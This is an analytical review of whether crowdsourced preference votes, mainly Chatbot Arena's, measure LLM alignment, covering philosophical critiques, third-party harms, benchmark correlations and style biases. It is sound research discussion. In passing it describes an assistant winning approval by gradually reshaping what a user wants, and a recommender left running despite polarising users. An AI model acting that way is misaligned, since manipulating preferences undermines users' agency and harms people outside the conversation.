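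This argument doesn't depend on objective moral facts. Gabriel points out that in practice a model would have to follow people's beliefs about value, whether or not those beliefs describe such facts. The tenant can believe that lying for money is wrong and still prefer the dishonest email, so even a perfect record of the tenant's preferences would not fully capture the tenant's own values.

Gabriel favours principles that leave room for the user's wishes but set limits on them. One example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they like unless they harm someone else. Since reasonable people disagree about morality, Gabriel doesn't want developers to pick the theory they think is true and build it into AI. He looks for fair ways to choose principles, such as finding those that people with different outlooks already share, asking what people would choose without knowing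 their own place in society, or putting principles to a vote.

### Why a preference may not represent a value

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences represent people's values. They call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks one option above another without including a reason. Honesty, beauty and health are "thick" concepts, which describe a thing as well as evaluate it. In their view, people usually construct their preferences from thick concepts like these, so a preference is a result of a person's values, not the values themselves.

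Two tenants might vote for the same email, one because it is honest and the other because it is short. If the shorter email contains a lie next time, they will vote differently, and their earlier votes could not have predicted this. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships, a choice that looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure.

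A long record of varied votes could show that a voter cares about honesty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system could in principle infer values this way, but they suspect that choices alone contain too little information. This limitation is mainly a reason to distrust predictions about new kinds of request, and votes can still provide some evidence of what people value.

### Values that don't fit on one scale

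Researchers who infer values from choices often assume that people choose an option with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's utility, or how much the person values it, and β is how reliably the person picks the option with higher utility. At β = 0 the choices are random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the option with higher utility. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities in place of strengths.

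The assumption treats people's mistakes as random noise, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that many are systematic and depend, for example, on the wording of the choice. The assumption also gives every option a number, so option A must be better than option B, worse than it or exactly as good.

A person may be unable to rank one option above another and yet not think them equally good. One example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If the two options were exactly equal, slightly lower rent in one country should settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. On Arena, someone who can't compare two answers can call them a tie or pick one anyway, and either vote counts toward the ratings like any other.

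This objection is limited. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single scale for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people willingly trade quality against cost or comfort against time. Many requests on Arena, including much of the programming, are probably of this kind. Arena can also use the Bradley–Terry formula to summarise votes without claiming that the ratings measure how much people value anything. The objection matters most when a user asks for advice about a major decision, because the best answer may recommend neither option.

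Preferences can change during a conversation. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a definition of alignment based on satisfied preferences can't distinguish a model that respects people's agency from one that wins approval by changing what they want. For example, if an assistant gradually taught a user to enjoy quarrels, the user would be satisfied with the quarrelsome emails it wrote. Most votes on Arena follow short conversations, which leave little time to change what someone wants, so the worry applies more to assistants that people use for years.

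### Standards for a social role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards that suit its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. They say a good assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what a person wants, and it admits when two options are hard to compare. It puts the person's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people. If asked for the deposit email, it might write a firm request for the money and explain why it had left out the claim about the burn.

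The people affected would negotiate these standards. Where negotiation is impractical, a system could follow rules they would probably agree to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is easier than agreeing on a single scale for everyone's preferences, and that it allows different standards for different systems.

They also think that some of what developers call preference training already aligns models with a standard. InstructGPT's paid raters, for example, weren't choosing answers they wanted for themselves, so their choices were evidence about a standard. On this view, preferences can serve as "proxies for our values", but models shouldn't ultimately be aligned with them. Arena's voters aren't given a standard to apply, so their votes are a less direct proxy.

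### People affected by an answer who don't get to vote

The tenant's email also affects the landlord. If the repair costs £200 and the lie works, the tenant gains £200 that the landlord should have kept. The tenant may know this and still vote for the email, so the problem is different from misconduct that the voter can't see. The vote accurately records the tenant's preference, but the landlord has no part in it.

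*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if its goals also take account of everyone it affects. In one example, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It succeeds, political polarisation rises sharply, and he leaves it running. The system is directly aligned but not socially aligned. A preference vote is at best evidence of direct alignment with the voter.

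A more representative sample of voters wouldn't solve this. Even if many landlords joined Arena, they would vote on answers to their own requests, not on the tenant's email. Angelopoulos's comparison of Arena to a democracy fails here because people in a democracy vote on rules that apply to everyone, while each Arena voter judges an answer that may affect someone else.

Even a preference utilitarian, who thinks the right action is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, should accept this objection, because the landlord's preferences count too. Voters do sometimes consider other people, and a conscientious tenant would vote against the lie, but then the landlord's protection depends on the tenant's conscience. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, which is good evidence that they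 would enjoy it but not that the model should do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

Gabriel later developed a related argument with Geoff Keeling, a researcher at Google. In *A matter of principle?* (2025), they argue that neither following human intentions nor being helpful, honest and harmless gives a model enough guidance. According to the abstract for a University of Oxford talk on the same theme, both approaches also neglect the need to justify a system's actions to the people they affect. The landlord could fairly ask for such a justification, and the tenant's approval would not provide one.

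### Every standard needs a judge

A defender of votes can reply that someone has to decide what a good assistant is and whether a given email meets that standard. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely settle concrete cases. He points to findings that in a substantial share of the comparisons developers use for training, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer. Honesty and kindness, for instance, may call for different emails. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov raise a similar problem in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). According to MINT Research's summary, they argue that crowdsourced judgements, RLHF and written principles all cannot justify a model's answers on questions where reasonable people disagree. Written standards therefore share some of the difficulties of votes.

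This reply applies particularly to Gabriel's "values", which *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes as too vaguely defined to put into practice. The paper suggests defining values as the criteria people use in choices when those criteria aren't merely a means to something else. Researchers could then ask people about past choices and the criteria that guided them.

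Testing alignment requires human judgement, but that doesn't make preference the right criterion. A tenant can prefer an email that contains a lie and still say, when asked, that it isn't honest. If people compared answers against an agreed standard, their judgements would be better evidence about alignment than votes for the answer they like, though they would still disagree about hard cases.

Who sets the standard also matters. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares leaving the decision to experts in ethics with leaving it to everyone affected. One argument for including everyone is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of choosing the correct option, the majority will be correct about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the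 time. The theorem also assumes that voters are independent, which they seldom are, and that there is a correct option. Someone who thinks an answer is right simply because people prefer it therefore can't use this argument.

### Better-informed preferences

Another reply is to keep preference as the test but improve the preferences. Arena could tell voters about factual errors, or ask them to vote again after using the answer. This would address many of the critics' examples. A tenant who knew about the photographs would reject the lie, and one who knew the law might stop settling for half the deposit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves treat informed preferences as a partial solution.

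Critics of preference as a test of alignment think that using a person's fully informed preferences instead fails when the person's values change for reasons other than learning. Someone who comes to love a quiet life after years in the city isn't necessarily better informed than before, so information alone doesn't determine which set of preferences an assistant should serve. Information also doesn't always make options comparable, since a person could know everything about two countries and still be unable to rank them.

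Edelman and colleagues raise a more general difficulty. Someone has to decide what counts as full information, and which choices to discard because addiction or pressure distorted them. Those decisions require a view about what is good for people that can't come from preferences. A defender of informed preferences can accept this and still use them as a practical test, but can no longer claim that the test relies on preferences alone. The test also leaves the landlord unprotected, because an informed tenant may not care about the landlord's interests.

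### The charge of paternalism

If preference isn't the test, a model might refuse what people choose and give them what someone else thinks is good for them. *Positive Alignment (2026)*, which argues for AI that supports human flourishing, acknowledges this problem. It asks when a system may resist a user's wishes for the sake of their long-term good, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define that good. The tenant may know that a harsh email could lose them the reference and still want to send it. A company that trained its model to insist on politeness would be overruling an adult's decision about their own affairs.

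This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to replace users' preferences with an expert's idea of their interests. It is weaker against the role-based proposal, since a good assistant can warn the tenant about the reference and then write the harsh email. Steingrüber and Baum also doubt that an assistant's built-in rules necessarily coerce its users. Coercion seems a more serious danger if people have no other model to use, and Steingrüber and Baum recommend safeguards against monopoly.

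When an answer affects only the person who asked for it, an informed preference deserves a lot of weight, and the critics' objection applies mainly to voters who are misinformed or manipulated. Experiments are needed to show how common such cases are. The charge of paternalism doesn't apply when the answer harms someone else. A model that refuses to lie about the burn is protecting the landlord, not telling the tenant how to live. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants (2024)* asks whether developers should consider only the user's goals and wellbeing or other people's too, and a test based on users' votes in effect counts only the user's.

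So none of these replies answers the third-party objection. An evaluation could address it by asking the landlord as well as the tenant, or by having raters check the email against rules that both could accept. This would be much harder for a harm like polarisation, which builds up over millions of answers and may not be noticeable in any one of them.

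## Whether votes capture what fixed benchmarks miss

Even if preferences are partial evidence of alignment, measuring them may not require votes. If scores on fixed benchmarks, which are cheaper, could predict how voters rank models, the votes would add little. If the two rankings differ, voters may have noticed something that no answer key covers, but they may also have clicked at random or favoured the longer answer whatever the question.

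Researchers can look for a different pattern in the votes under each of these explanations. Nobody can predict random clicks. A fixed habit, such as a taste for long answers, would be equally strong on every kind of request. Judgement about what suits a particular person and task should vary with both.

### Predicting preferences from benchmark scores

The most optimistic result comes from Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*. They ran four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model on 160 benchmarks. They also paid 2,104 raters to compare the four models with GPT-3.5 in about 13,000 dialogues, with at least three raters for each comparison. On most benchmarks, the models that scored higher also got better ratings. The researchers then fitted a formula to three of the models at a time and used it to predict the fourth model's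 ratings from its benchmark scores. The predictions were close to the actual ratings.

Most benchmarks, however, did not correlate with ratings for help with language, such as making a sentence friendlier, or for open question answering. The correlation was negative for safety prompts and for prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, so models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings on them. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests were poor.

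Four models are too few to support firm conclusions, especially when they belong to one family and differ mainly in size, because any two scores that improve with size will correlate. Four models can also be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a meaningless benchmark has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the raters' order exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues report that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations they found, but data on four models can't produce more than three. They warn that their predictions may not hold for other models.

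Gutierrez and colleagues had data on more than 4,000 open models. Their method keeps the benchmark questions but stops counting them equally. Each question gets a weight w, and a model's score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ,

where x is 1 if the model got the question right and 0 if it didn't. To find the weights, the researchers took pairs of models in which one was preferred to the other. For each pair they calculated a penalty,

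log(1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))),

where s₁ is the preferred model's score. The penalty is large when the preferred model has the lower score, and the program adjusts the weights to make the total penalty as small as possible. This amounts to fitting the Bradley–Terry formula with the weighted score as the model's strength.

They fitted the weights on smaller models and tested them on 142 models with 70 billion parameters or more. For helpfulness, the ordinary benchmark average correlated only 0.15 with the target ranking, and the best single task reached 0.49. Reweighting the questions raised the correlation to 0.71 and the share of pairs in the right order from 54% to 78%. For honesty, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.71. An overall benchmark score can therefore be a poor guide to preferences even when the answers behind it contain much relevant information.

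However, the target rankings in this experiment came from reward models rather than human votes, and the results depended heavily on which reward model was used. With a different one for helpfulness, reweighting raised the correlation only from 0.04 to 0.33. The method also needs a preference ranking to learn from, so it could get more use out of existing votes but would not remove the need to collect them. It worked best with about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Some groups of 20 models were enough, but the researchers found them only by trying many groups.

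The weights don't show what people want, either. In one experiment, the target was a ranking on physics questions. The questions with the largest weights included one about where a character would look for a gradebook and one that asked for a rap without certain words, while several geometry problems had a weight of zero. Weights can also be negative, so a correct answer sometimes lowers a model's score. A developer could use such a benchmark to guess how a new model will rank, but not to learn how to improve the model.

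### Why a high correlation says little about the leading models

In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) used Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models from April 2025 for a comparison with actual votes. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

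| Benchmark | How it scores answers | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | A program checks whether the answer follows precise instructions | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard | An LLM judge compares answers to 500 difficult user prompts | 0.91 |
| MixEval | Mostly known answers to benchmark questions that resemble user queries | 0.82 |
| AlpacaEval | An LLM judge compares answers to 805 varied instructions | 0.76 |

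IFEval's result is surprising because its scoring doesn't involve taste. Liu and colleagues predicted much of Arena's order without looking at the models' own answers. They asked each model to choose between pairs of other models' answers and counted how often it agreed with GPT-4o or Claude. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.86 and 0.89 with Arena's. A likely explanation is that general capability improves all of these results, including the votes.

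The benchmarks designed to predict human preferences matched Arena less closely than their makers had reported at release, and the drop was largest for AlpacaEval and MixEval. Liu and colleagues think this is because they tested stronger models, which may be harder to rank. Developers may also have started to train for these benchmarks, which would raise scores without winning more votes.

A correlation of 0.9 sounds high enough to make votes unnecessary, but it depends heavily on how different the models are. The formula, when there are no ties, is

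ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Suppose voters rank eight models A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, and a benchmark ranks them C, B, A, D, E, F, G, H. Only A and C are out of place, by two positions each, so Σd² is 8 and

ρ = 1 − 48/504 = 0.905.

Yet the benchmark ranks the best three models, A, B and C, in reverse order, so the correlation among these three is −1. Someone can safely use the benchmark to avoid a bad model, but would do better choosing at random between A, B and C than following its ranking.

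In the data from Liu and colleagues, Arena-Hard's correlation with Arena is similarly weaker among the top models. It is 0.905 before rounding across models ranked from 10th (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 119th (a Tulu 2 model) on Arena. For the ten of these models that Arena ranked highest, the same scores give a correlation of only about 0.34. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, came ninth of the ten on Arena but third on Arena-Hard, while the largest Llama 3.1 model came fifth on Arena and ninth on Arena-Hard.

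The correlation of 0.34 is very uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from −0.4 to 0.8 for ten models. Arena's ranking of close competitors is also uncertain, because their margins of error often overlap. A low correlation therefore shows that a benchmark can't replace votes for ranking the top models, but it doesn't show that the votes are right.

Fixed benchmarks and votes also rank more recent models differently. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Arena, tested 18 models ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to GPT-4.1 mini. They ranked the models by fixed benchmarks alone and compared the results with Arena's public rankings for the same subjects. The correlation was 0.76 for coding, 0.68 for mathematics and 0.70 for expert questions. Even in mathematics, where many problems have a definite answer, the models that solve the most problems aren't always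 the ones voters prefer.

### Whether the difference is only noise

The same paper contains a check on whether the rest is noise. Arena has trained a reward model on more than five million human comparisons. Li and colleagues used it to score the 18 models' answers to prompts from Arena, then ranked the models by those scores. This ranking correlated at 0.85 to 0.87 with Arena's public rankings in the three subjects, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for the fixed benchmarks. A reward model can't learn to predict random clicks, so votes seem to contain regular patterns that the benchmarks miss.

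With 18 models, chance could account for part of the improvement. The prompts also differ, since the reward model scored answers to the kind of request voters make. A publicly available reward model did much worse on the same answers, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.54, so a general-purpose model of human preferences doesn't always reproduce Arena's ranking.

A preference can be predictable without being a good judgement. A reward model can learn that voters like long answers as easily as that they like correct ones. Finding out whether people adapt their choices to the request requires examining individual votes.

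### How preferences vary with the request and the person

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 English-language votes that Arena collected in 2024 and 2025. They had a language model score the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10 and recorded features such as length, tables, emoji and links. They estimated how much each feature influenced the vote, using a model much like Bradley–Terry in which an answer's strength depends on its features, the prompt and the voter.

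Benchmark scores and votes can differ partly because a benchmark score describes a model's average performance on the benchmark's questions, while a voter reacts to a particular answer. In one study, models with higher benchmark scores gave more accurate answers on average (a correlation of 0.66), but differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy. The rest was variation among answers from the same model, partly because some questions are harder than others.

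Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, although mostly when an answer was bad. All else equal, the average voter chose an answer that scored 7 over one that scored 3 about 73% of the time, but chose a perfect 10 over a 7 only 57% of the time. Voters also favored longer answers, choosing one that was a standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal answer 60% of the time.

These effects changed with the prompt. Fradkin and colleagues summarised each prompt in three numbers, based on which features winning answers tend to have. The first number is high for prompts where long, heavily formatted answers usually win. When it was one standard deviation above average, the penalty for inaccuracy was only 58% of its usual size, and the win rate of a perfectly accurate answer over one scoring 7 fell from 57% to 54%. When the second number was one standard deviation above average, the longer answer's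 win rate rose from 60% to 66%. So voters don't apply one fixed rule to every request, but the changes are fairly small. Three numbers are a crude summary of a prompt, and a more detailed one might reveal larger changes.

Preferences varied considerably between voters. Including a table raised an answer's chance of winning to 54% for the average voter, but an estimated 42% of voters preferred answers without one. About 46% disliked emoji, and 9% preferred shorter answers. The model also implies that 16% of voters gave no weight to accuracy, though errors in the accuracy scores may explain part of this.

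To find out how much these differences matter, the researchers simulated a service that could choose among answers from ten models. They compared it with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average appeal of the ten. When the service picked the answer that the average user would like best, it beat Gemini 54% of the time. When it also accounted for the individual user's tastes, it won 65% of the time, even though the models it picked averaged 63 on benchmarks, compared with Gemini's 70.

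Part of this advantage comes from having ten answers to choose from, because a single model's answers to the same prompt vary in quality. When the simulated service chose among ten answers from Gemini alone, it won 56% of the time when choosing for an average user and 61% when it knew the user's tastes. Having ten different models therefore helped only when the service knew those tastes. All these win rates are predictions from the fitted model, and Fradkin and colleagues collected no new votes to test them.

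The differences the analysis finds between voters may not be lasting. Arena links only some votes to the same person, mostly within one sitting, and the analysis doesn't use those links. It therefore can't distinguish a lasting difference between two people from one person wanting different things at different times, such as a table for a budget today and plain text for a condolence letter tomorrow. Some of what it treats as taste may also be a passing mood. Researchers would need to follow the same voters for longer to tell these apart.

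Votes reflect variation in preferences that a benchmark with one answer key can't. But Arena's overall ranking averages out most of this variation, because a vote for a response with a table cancels a vote against one. So the individual votes are better evidence of how preferences vary with context than the overall ranking is.

### Human votes against LLM judges

An LLM judge can also assess open-ended answers, and it costs much less than a crowd of voters. If such judges reliably chose the same answers as people, researchers would need votes only to check the judges occasionally.

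*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on data analysis. On the project's site, users upload a dataset and describe a task, and two models each carry out the whole analysis and write a report. Users vote without knowing which model wrote which report. The researchers collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models, then had three LLM judges choose between the reports in 500 of the pairs.

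Each judge agreed with the human vote 66% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% expected from coin tosses. When the researchers ranked the models by each judge's choices, the correlations with the human ranking were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.64. These numbers probably understate the judges' accuracy. Only one person voted on each pair, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. The graduate students who checked Arena's votes didn't always agree with the voters either, though they judged much shorter answers. A ranking of 12 models from 500 votes is also noisy, so even a judge that perfectly predicted what people generally prefer wouldn't match it exactly.

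Still, the disagreements followed a consistent pattern, which noise would not produce. People chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the average judge, and they also chose the longer report more often. The judges more often favoured analyses that used more software tools and produced more files, and their explanations emphasised validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

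People also chose the faster analysis more often than the judges did (37% of the time, compared with 31%). Votes may capture something real here that the judges miss, because users had to wait an average of 12 minutes for each analysis.

Other disagreements reflect less well on the voters. In 37 pairs, all three judges thought that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Voters chose the more correct report in only 15 of these pairs (41%), while the judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time. One pair concerned survival analysis, which studies how long it takes for something to happen. The voter preferred the report with better charts. Two judges explained that the other report properly handled cases whose outcome was still unknown and didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same, a mistake that could badly mislead someone using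 the analysis to choose a medical treatment.

With 37 pairs, this result has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, so people may have chosen the more correct report half the time. The judges also decided which report was more correct, which biases a test of whether they prefer correct reports in their favor. An independent statistician would have to check the reports to find out how often the voters were wrong.

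Sun and colleagues suggest that users look for the main findings quickly and don't check the methods in full. If so, a user's vote is better evidence than an LLM judge's assessment that a report was clear and useful to the person who asked for it. The vote is probably weaker evidence that the report is correct, since a judge may be better at noticing that its conclusion doesn't follow.

### The choice without the reason

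People who vote on their own requests know things they left out of the prompt. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) uses the question "Is coffee good for you?" as an example. A good answer for a pregnant woman differs from a good answer for a student before an exam. Someone who judges the answers without knowing who asked has to guess, so the verdict may be arbitrary. The paper finds that widely used benchmark datasets are full of such questions.

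Its solution is to write the context down. A language model generates follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Are you pregnant?" and "Yes", and evaluators see these together with the original question. Different sets of answers represent different people, so researchers can test whether a model's usual reply suits some of them better than others. Anyone can see the context behind each judgement and repeat the test. But the context is invented, so it may leave out something that matters to real users, or describe people who would never ask the question.

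Unlike a fixed benchmark, a preference vote comes from a real context, because the voter is the person who needs the answer. But Arena records only the prompt, the two answers and the choice. If a pregnant woman votes for the answer that warns about caffeine, the record doesn't show that she was pregnant. A researcher might conclude from it that people like cautious answers, and a developer who trains on it might make the model warn users who aren't pregnant too. The models weren't told about the pregnancy either, so the answer she chose suited her only by chance.

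A vote for "both are bad" leaves out even more, because it could mean that both answers contained errors, were based on a misreading of the question or were refusals. Such votes made up 15% of those that Fradkin and colleagues studied.

Asking voters for their reasons would recover some of this. On DSArena, users can label their votes with reasons, and they did so for 1,751 of the 2,038 comparisons. They chose "more complete" in 61% of these, "more accurate" in 48% and "better charts" in 32%. Claude Opus 5 led the overall ranking, but GPT-5.6 Sol led among the votes labelled "more accurate", so someone who cares mostly about accuracy might not choose the overall winner. The labels don't show whether the users were right, though, because a user who overlooks an error in a report can still label it "more accurate".

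## What sways a vote besides the quality of the answer

### Errors that voters miss

A voter who overlooks an error may reward a wrong answer. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check votes from a random sample of 160 Arena comparisons, each between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13b or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students, who served as expert raters, spent three to five minutes on each comparison and didn't know which model had written which answer.

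| Who agreed with whom | Llama-2-13b comparisons | GPT-3.5 Turbo comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and the first expert | 73% | 74% |
| Voters and the second expert | 78% | 83% |
| The two experts | 90% | 79% |

The researchers thought the experts disagreed with each other mostly over prompts with no single right answer. They attributed the voters' extra disagreement with the experts mostly to voters' mistakes, but this extra disagreement is clear only in the Llama comparisons. In the others, the second expert agreed with the voters at least as often as with the first expert.

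These agreement rates are also inflated because GPT-4 Turbo usually won, and two people who both usually pick the same model will often agree by chance. In this sample, voters favoured GPT-4 Turbo 76% to 81% of the time and the experts 83% to 89%. Ignoring ties, independent choices at those rates would match 67% to 75% of the time, not much less than the 73% to 83% in the table. The check is therefore good evidence that voters can tell a much stronger model from a weaker one, but weak evidence that they notice when the stronger model has given the worse answer.

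The experts preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-13b by a wider margin than the voters did. The experts' choices correspond to a gap of 330 to 370 rating points, compared with about 250 for the voters. The voters' mistakes made the lead look smaller but didn't change the order. If two models were nearly equal in quality, a habit that many voters share could easily decide which one ranks higher.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly checked votes about models that search the web. Three experts judged 100 comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat every disagreement as a voter's mistake, since only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it.

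Surge AI, which sells expert ratings to AI developers and so competes with Arena for their money, reports a much worse result. It examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the voter chose an answer that claimed a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so the claim is false. In another, the winning answer named the wrong scene for a line in *The Wizard of Oz*.

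Surge doesn't explain how it selected the votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew what the voters had chosen or how it counted ties. If every vote had named a winner, someone tossing a coin would disagree with about 50% of them. Taken at face value, Surge's 52% would mean that voters are slightly worse than chance at picking the better answer, which doesn't fit the other two checks. Surge may have picked an unusually doubtful set of votes, or counted "tie" and "both are bad" as disagreements whenever its own judges preferred one answer. It also claims that voters skim for two seconds before they click, but gives no data on reading times. The examples show that voters sometimes reward plain errors, but the 52% is not a usable estimate of how often they do.

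In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji showed crowdworkers, experts and LLM judges a set of answers generated with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Anyone can see at a glance that an answer is short or badly written, but a reader can't tell that a date is wrong just by looking at it.

### How much formatting and length matter

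In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured which visible traits correlate with winning votes. They used 10,000 English conversations from Arena, from June to August 2024, and a list of 40 traits such as "is more polite" or "uses more bold and italics text". For each trait, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) picked the answer that showed more of it, or recorded that the trait didn't apply. They then compared these labels with the votes. They did the same for PRISM, a collection of about 8,000 rated conversations focused on controversial and value-laden subjects.

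They summarise each trait in a number they call strength:

strength = (2a − 1) × r.

Here r is the share of comparisons in which the two answers differ on the trait, and a is the share of those comparisons in which people chose the answer with more of it. Strength is 1 if the answers always differ and people always choose the one with more of the trait, 0 if the trait has no connection with people's choices, and negative if people tend to choose the answer with less of it. Structured formatting had the highest strength of all 40 traits on Arena, 0.17, compared with 0.09 on PRISM. Bold and italics had a strength of 0.08 on Arena and 0.01 on PRISM. Containing less harmful information had a strength of −0.02 on Arena and 0.05 on PRISM.

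Separating the two parts of the formula changes the picture. The percentages below follow from the published figures and are approximate.

| Trait | Arena: answers differ | Arena: answer with more of it wins | PRISM: answers differ | PRISM: answer with more of it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 20% | 73% |
| Bold and italics | 60% | 57% | 2% | 68% |
| Length | 96% | 58% | 94% | 64% |
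| Factual correctness | 30% | 68% | 26% | 76% |
| Less harmful information | 6% | 34% | 12% | 69% |

Formatting has a higher strength on Arena than on PRISM because Arena's answers differ in formatting far more often. This may be because headings and lists are more useful in answers about code than in conversations about abortion. When two answers do differ in structure or bold text, PRISM's raters choose the more formatted one more often than Arena's voters do. A model's formatting habits can therefore affect its Arena rating a great deal, even though each voter has only a mild preference for formatting.

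When one answer contained less harmful content, PRISM's raters chose it about two times in three, but Arena's voters chose it only about one time in three. This may partly be because Arena's voters dislike refusals, which usually contain nothing harmful. When only one answer refused, or one refused more firmly, they chose the refusal or the firmer refusal about one time in eight. Answers rarely differed in harmfulness, so it had little effect on Arena's ranking. But that effect favoured more harmful answers, so a high Arena rating is no evidence that a model avoids harm.

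The row on factual correctness is the least certain. When Findeis and a co-author labelled 101 comparisons by hand, the language model's labels matched theirs 95% of the time on which answer was longer and 89% of the time on which was better structured, but only 64% of the time on which was more correct. The model may also mistake a tidy answer for a correct one, as people do. Still, the row is consistent with the work of Fradkin and colleagues, who used a different method and found that accuracy influenced votes more than any feature of presentation.

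Experts favor longer answers and structured formatting only slightly less than non-experts do. Findeis and colleagues also studied MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same pairs of answers. The strength of the preference for longer answers was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The three groups ranked in the same order for structured formatting. Replacing Arena's voters with experts would therefore preserve most of this preference, and replacing them with an LLM judge like GPT-4 Turbo would make it a little stronger.

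### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation can make an answer look trustworthy without making it more reliable. Miroyan and colleagues studied this in Arena's search section, which shows users answers with links to web pages. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025 and found that users tended to prefer answers with more citations.

To test whether the content of cited pages affected votes, the researchers had a language model split the answers in about 800 conversations into separate claims. For each claim with a link, the program fetched the page and classified it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The researchers added the number of citations of each type to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how much each type raised an answer's chance of winning.

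Users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. The coefficients were 0.27 and 0.29, so a one-unit advantage in either kind would raise an otherwise evenly matched answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no clear effect. In many of the irrelevant cases, the model had cited a page on a related subject or claimed slightly more than the page supported. Users would have had to open and read the page to notice, and apparently few did.

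These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Models that cite many sources may also write better answers in ways the analysis didn't measure.

Votes show a different pattern on SciArena, a platform where researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature. *SciArena* (2025) reports that these voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Length also mattered less, with a coefficient of 0.14 compared with 0.25 on Arena and 0.33 in Arena's search section. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that SciArena voters were 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an answer with many more citations than its rival, and 1.8 points more likely to choose one whose citations were more diverse.

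Knowing the literature probably helps people see which references matter. That can't fully explain the difference between the two platforms, because their questions and answers also differ. But the difference does show that voters don't always favor answers with more links, and that how much presentation sways them can depend on who they are and what they are judging.

### How style control works

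Arena's main response to these effects is statistical. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds the visible differences between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − y + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))).

As before, x and y are the strengths of the two models. The four z terms measure how much the answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each g is a coefficient for how much that difference sways voters. Each z starts as

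(A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount),

so that a difference counts for more between short answers than between long ones. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) give 20/60, or 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give only 20/1020, or 0.02. LMSYS then rescales the values so that the coefficients can be compared with one another.

The program fits the strengths and the coefficients together. It can separate a model's strength from its style because each model's answers vary in length. If a model that usually writes long answers wins less often when its answer is the shorter one, the program attributes part of its success to length. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, so it estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

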